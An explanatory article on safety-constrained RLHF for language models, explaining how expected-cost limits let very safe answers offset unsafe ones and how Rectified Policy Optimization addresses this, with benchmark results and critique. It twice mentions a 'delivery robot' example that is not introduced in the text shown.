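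Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to earn a high reward. In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgments about helpfulness and harm. A reward model then scores each answer y to a prompt x for helpfulness, R(x, y), and a cost model scores it for harm, C(x, y). Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, write the training problem as

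maximize E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0.

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. The expectation is over the prompts in the training set and the model's randomly sampled answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as solving the problem with a primal-dual method.

A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, so it would be natural to require this of every response. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), that problem is hard to solve with neural networks because the requirement covers every possible response. Many researchers therefore limit the expected cost instead.

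### How very safe answers offset unsafe ones

Peng and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose a model's answers have a cost of −1 for 90% of prompts and +5 for the other 10%. The average is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the model meets the limit even though one answer in ten is unsafe.

The delivery robot can only build up credit by staying below its budget, and its cost can't fall below zero. The cost of an answer has no such floor, so a few extremely safe answers can offset many unsafe ones. With a cost of −10 for each extremely safe answer and +5 for each unsafe one, the model would meet the limit even if two thirds of its answers were unsafe.

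The way researchers train the cost model makes this worse. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the cost model treats the probability that people label an answer unsafe as

e^C / (1 + e^C).

A cost of +5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability of an unsafe label, −5 to 0.7%, and −10 to about 1 in 22,000. Lowering a safe answer's cost from −5 to −10 prevents hardly any harm, since its probability of an unsafe label was already below 1%. But it lowers the total cost by 5, enough to offset an almost certainly unsafe answer with a cost of +5.

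The average also depends on which prompts people send. In the example with costs of −1 and +5, the model meets the limit as long as risky prompts make up no more than one sixth of the total. If their share rises from 10% to 20%, the average rises to +0.2 and the same model breaks the limit. A model could therefore exceed the limit in use if users send a larger share of risky prompts than the training set contains.

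### The rectified penalty

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, replaces C with max(0, C), so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts and the cost model sorts the answers into safe and unsafe. For safe answers, training improves only helpfulness. For unsafe ones, it improves helpfulness minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. The penalty weight then changes by

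λ ← min(λ + α · average of max(0, C), λ_max),

where α is a step size.

In the example with costs of −1 and +5, the average is below the limit, so an ordinary multiplier would fall by 0.4α and training would put less weight on safety. The rectified weight rises by 0.5α. It never falls, and it stops rising only when every answer in the batch is safe or the weight reaches its cap.

Under the same rule, the delivery robot's shortcut would score 10 − 4λ. Once λ exceeds 1.5, the robot would always take the cautious route, as it does when every delivery must stay within the budget.

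Peng and colleagues prove that, if the penalty can grow without limit, the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. A capped penalty is only a strong incentive for safe answers. The penalty also depends on the cost model, so an unsafe answer that the cost model scores as safe gets no penalty.

### Measured effect

Peng and colleagues tested the compensation problem on a model that met the limit on average even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. After further training with a limit on expected cost, a high share of its answers were still unsafe. Training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

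They also used two small language models to compare RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that limits expected harm. The table gives the average cost, the share of answers that the cost model scores as unsafe, the change in the helpfulness score, and the share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe on a different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Unsafe answers | Change in helpfulness | Safe according to GPT-4 |
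|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 56.0% | – | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | −0.19 | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 58.4% | – | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | +2.90 | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe.

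RePO had the fewest unsafe answers on both models and did not lower the helpfulness score. On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO gained 2.74 more in helpfulness but violated even the limit on the average. The scores also don't show how much helpfulness a perfectly tuned method with a limit on expected cost could have kept.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone. But RePO also had a lower average cost on both models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger pressure on safety in general. A cleaner test would compare two models with the same average cost. For Alpaca-7B, they used a published Safe RLHF model, so its settings may also have differed in other ways. RePO was also trained with the same models that scored cost and helpfulness in the first three columns, which favors RePO. RePO also ranks first in GPT-4's judgments, which don't have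 this problem.

The test used one answer per prompt, so it cannot distinguish prompts that always produce unsafe answers from prompts that sometimes do. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 2% of the time, a single test will probably not show one, but a user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

### Later work on constrained alignment

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes HC-RLHF because Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. HC-RLHF adds a guarantee that holds with high probability, which addresses the risk that training or estimation fails. But if the guarantee still applies to expected harm, very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

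A 2026 method called RAD addresses the compensation problem more directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Such a constraint usually requires that the share of answers above any given cost be no larger than in a reference distribution. An answer with a cost of −10 then cannot offset one at +5. But if the reference model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts, the constraint allows the new model to do so too.

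Many methods still start from a limit on expected cost, including the primal-dual method of *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* and the method of the 2026 paper on inference-time alignment. The second leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer. No one seems to have independently tested RePO's advantage at equal average cost yet.
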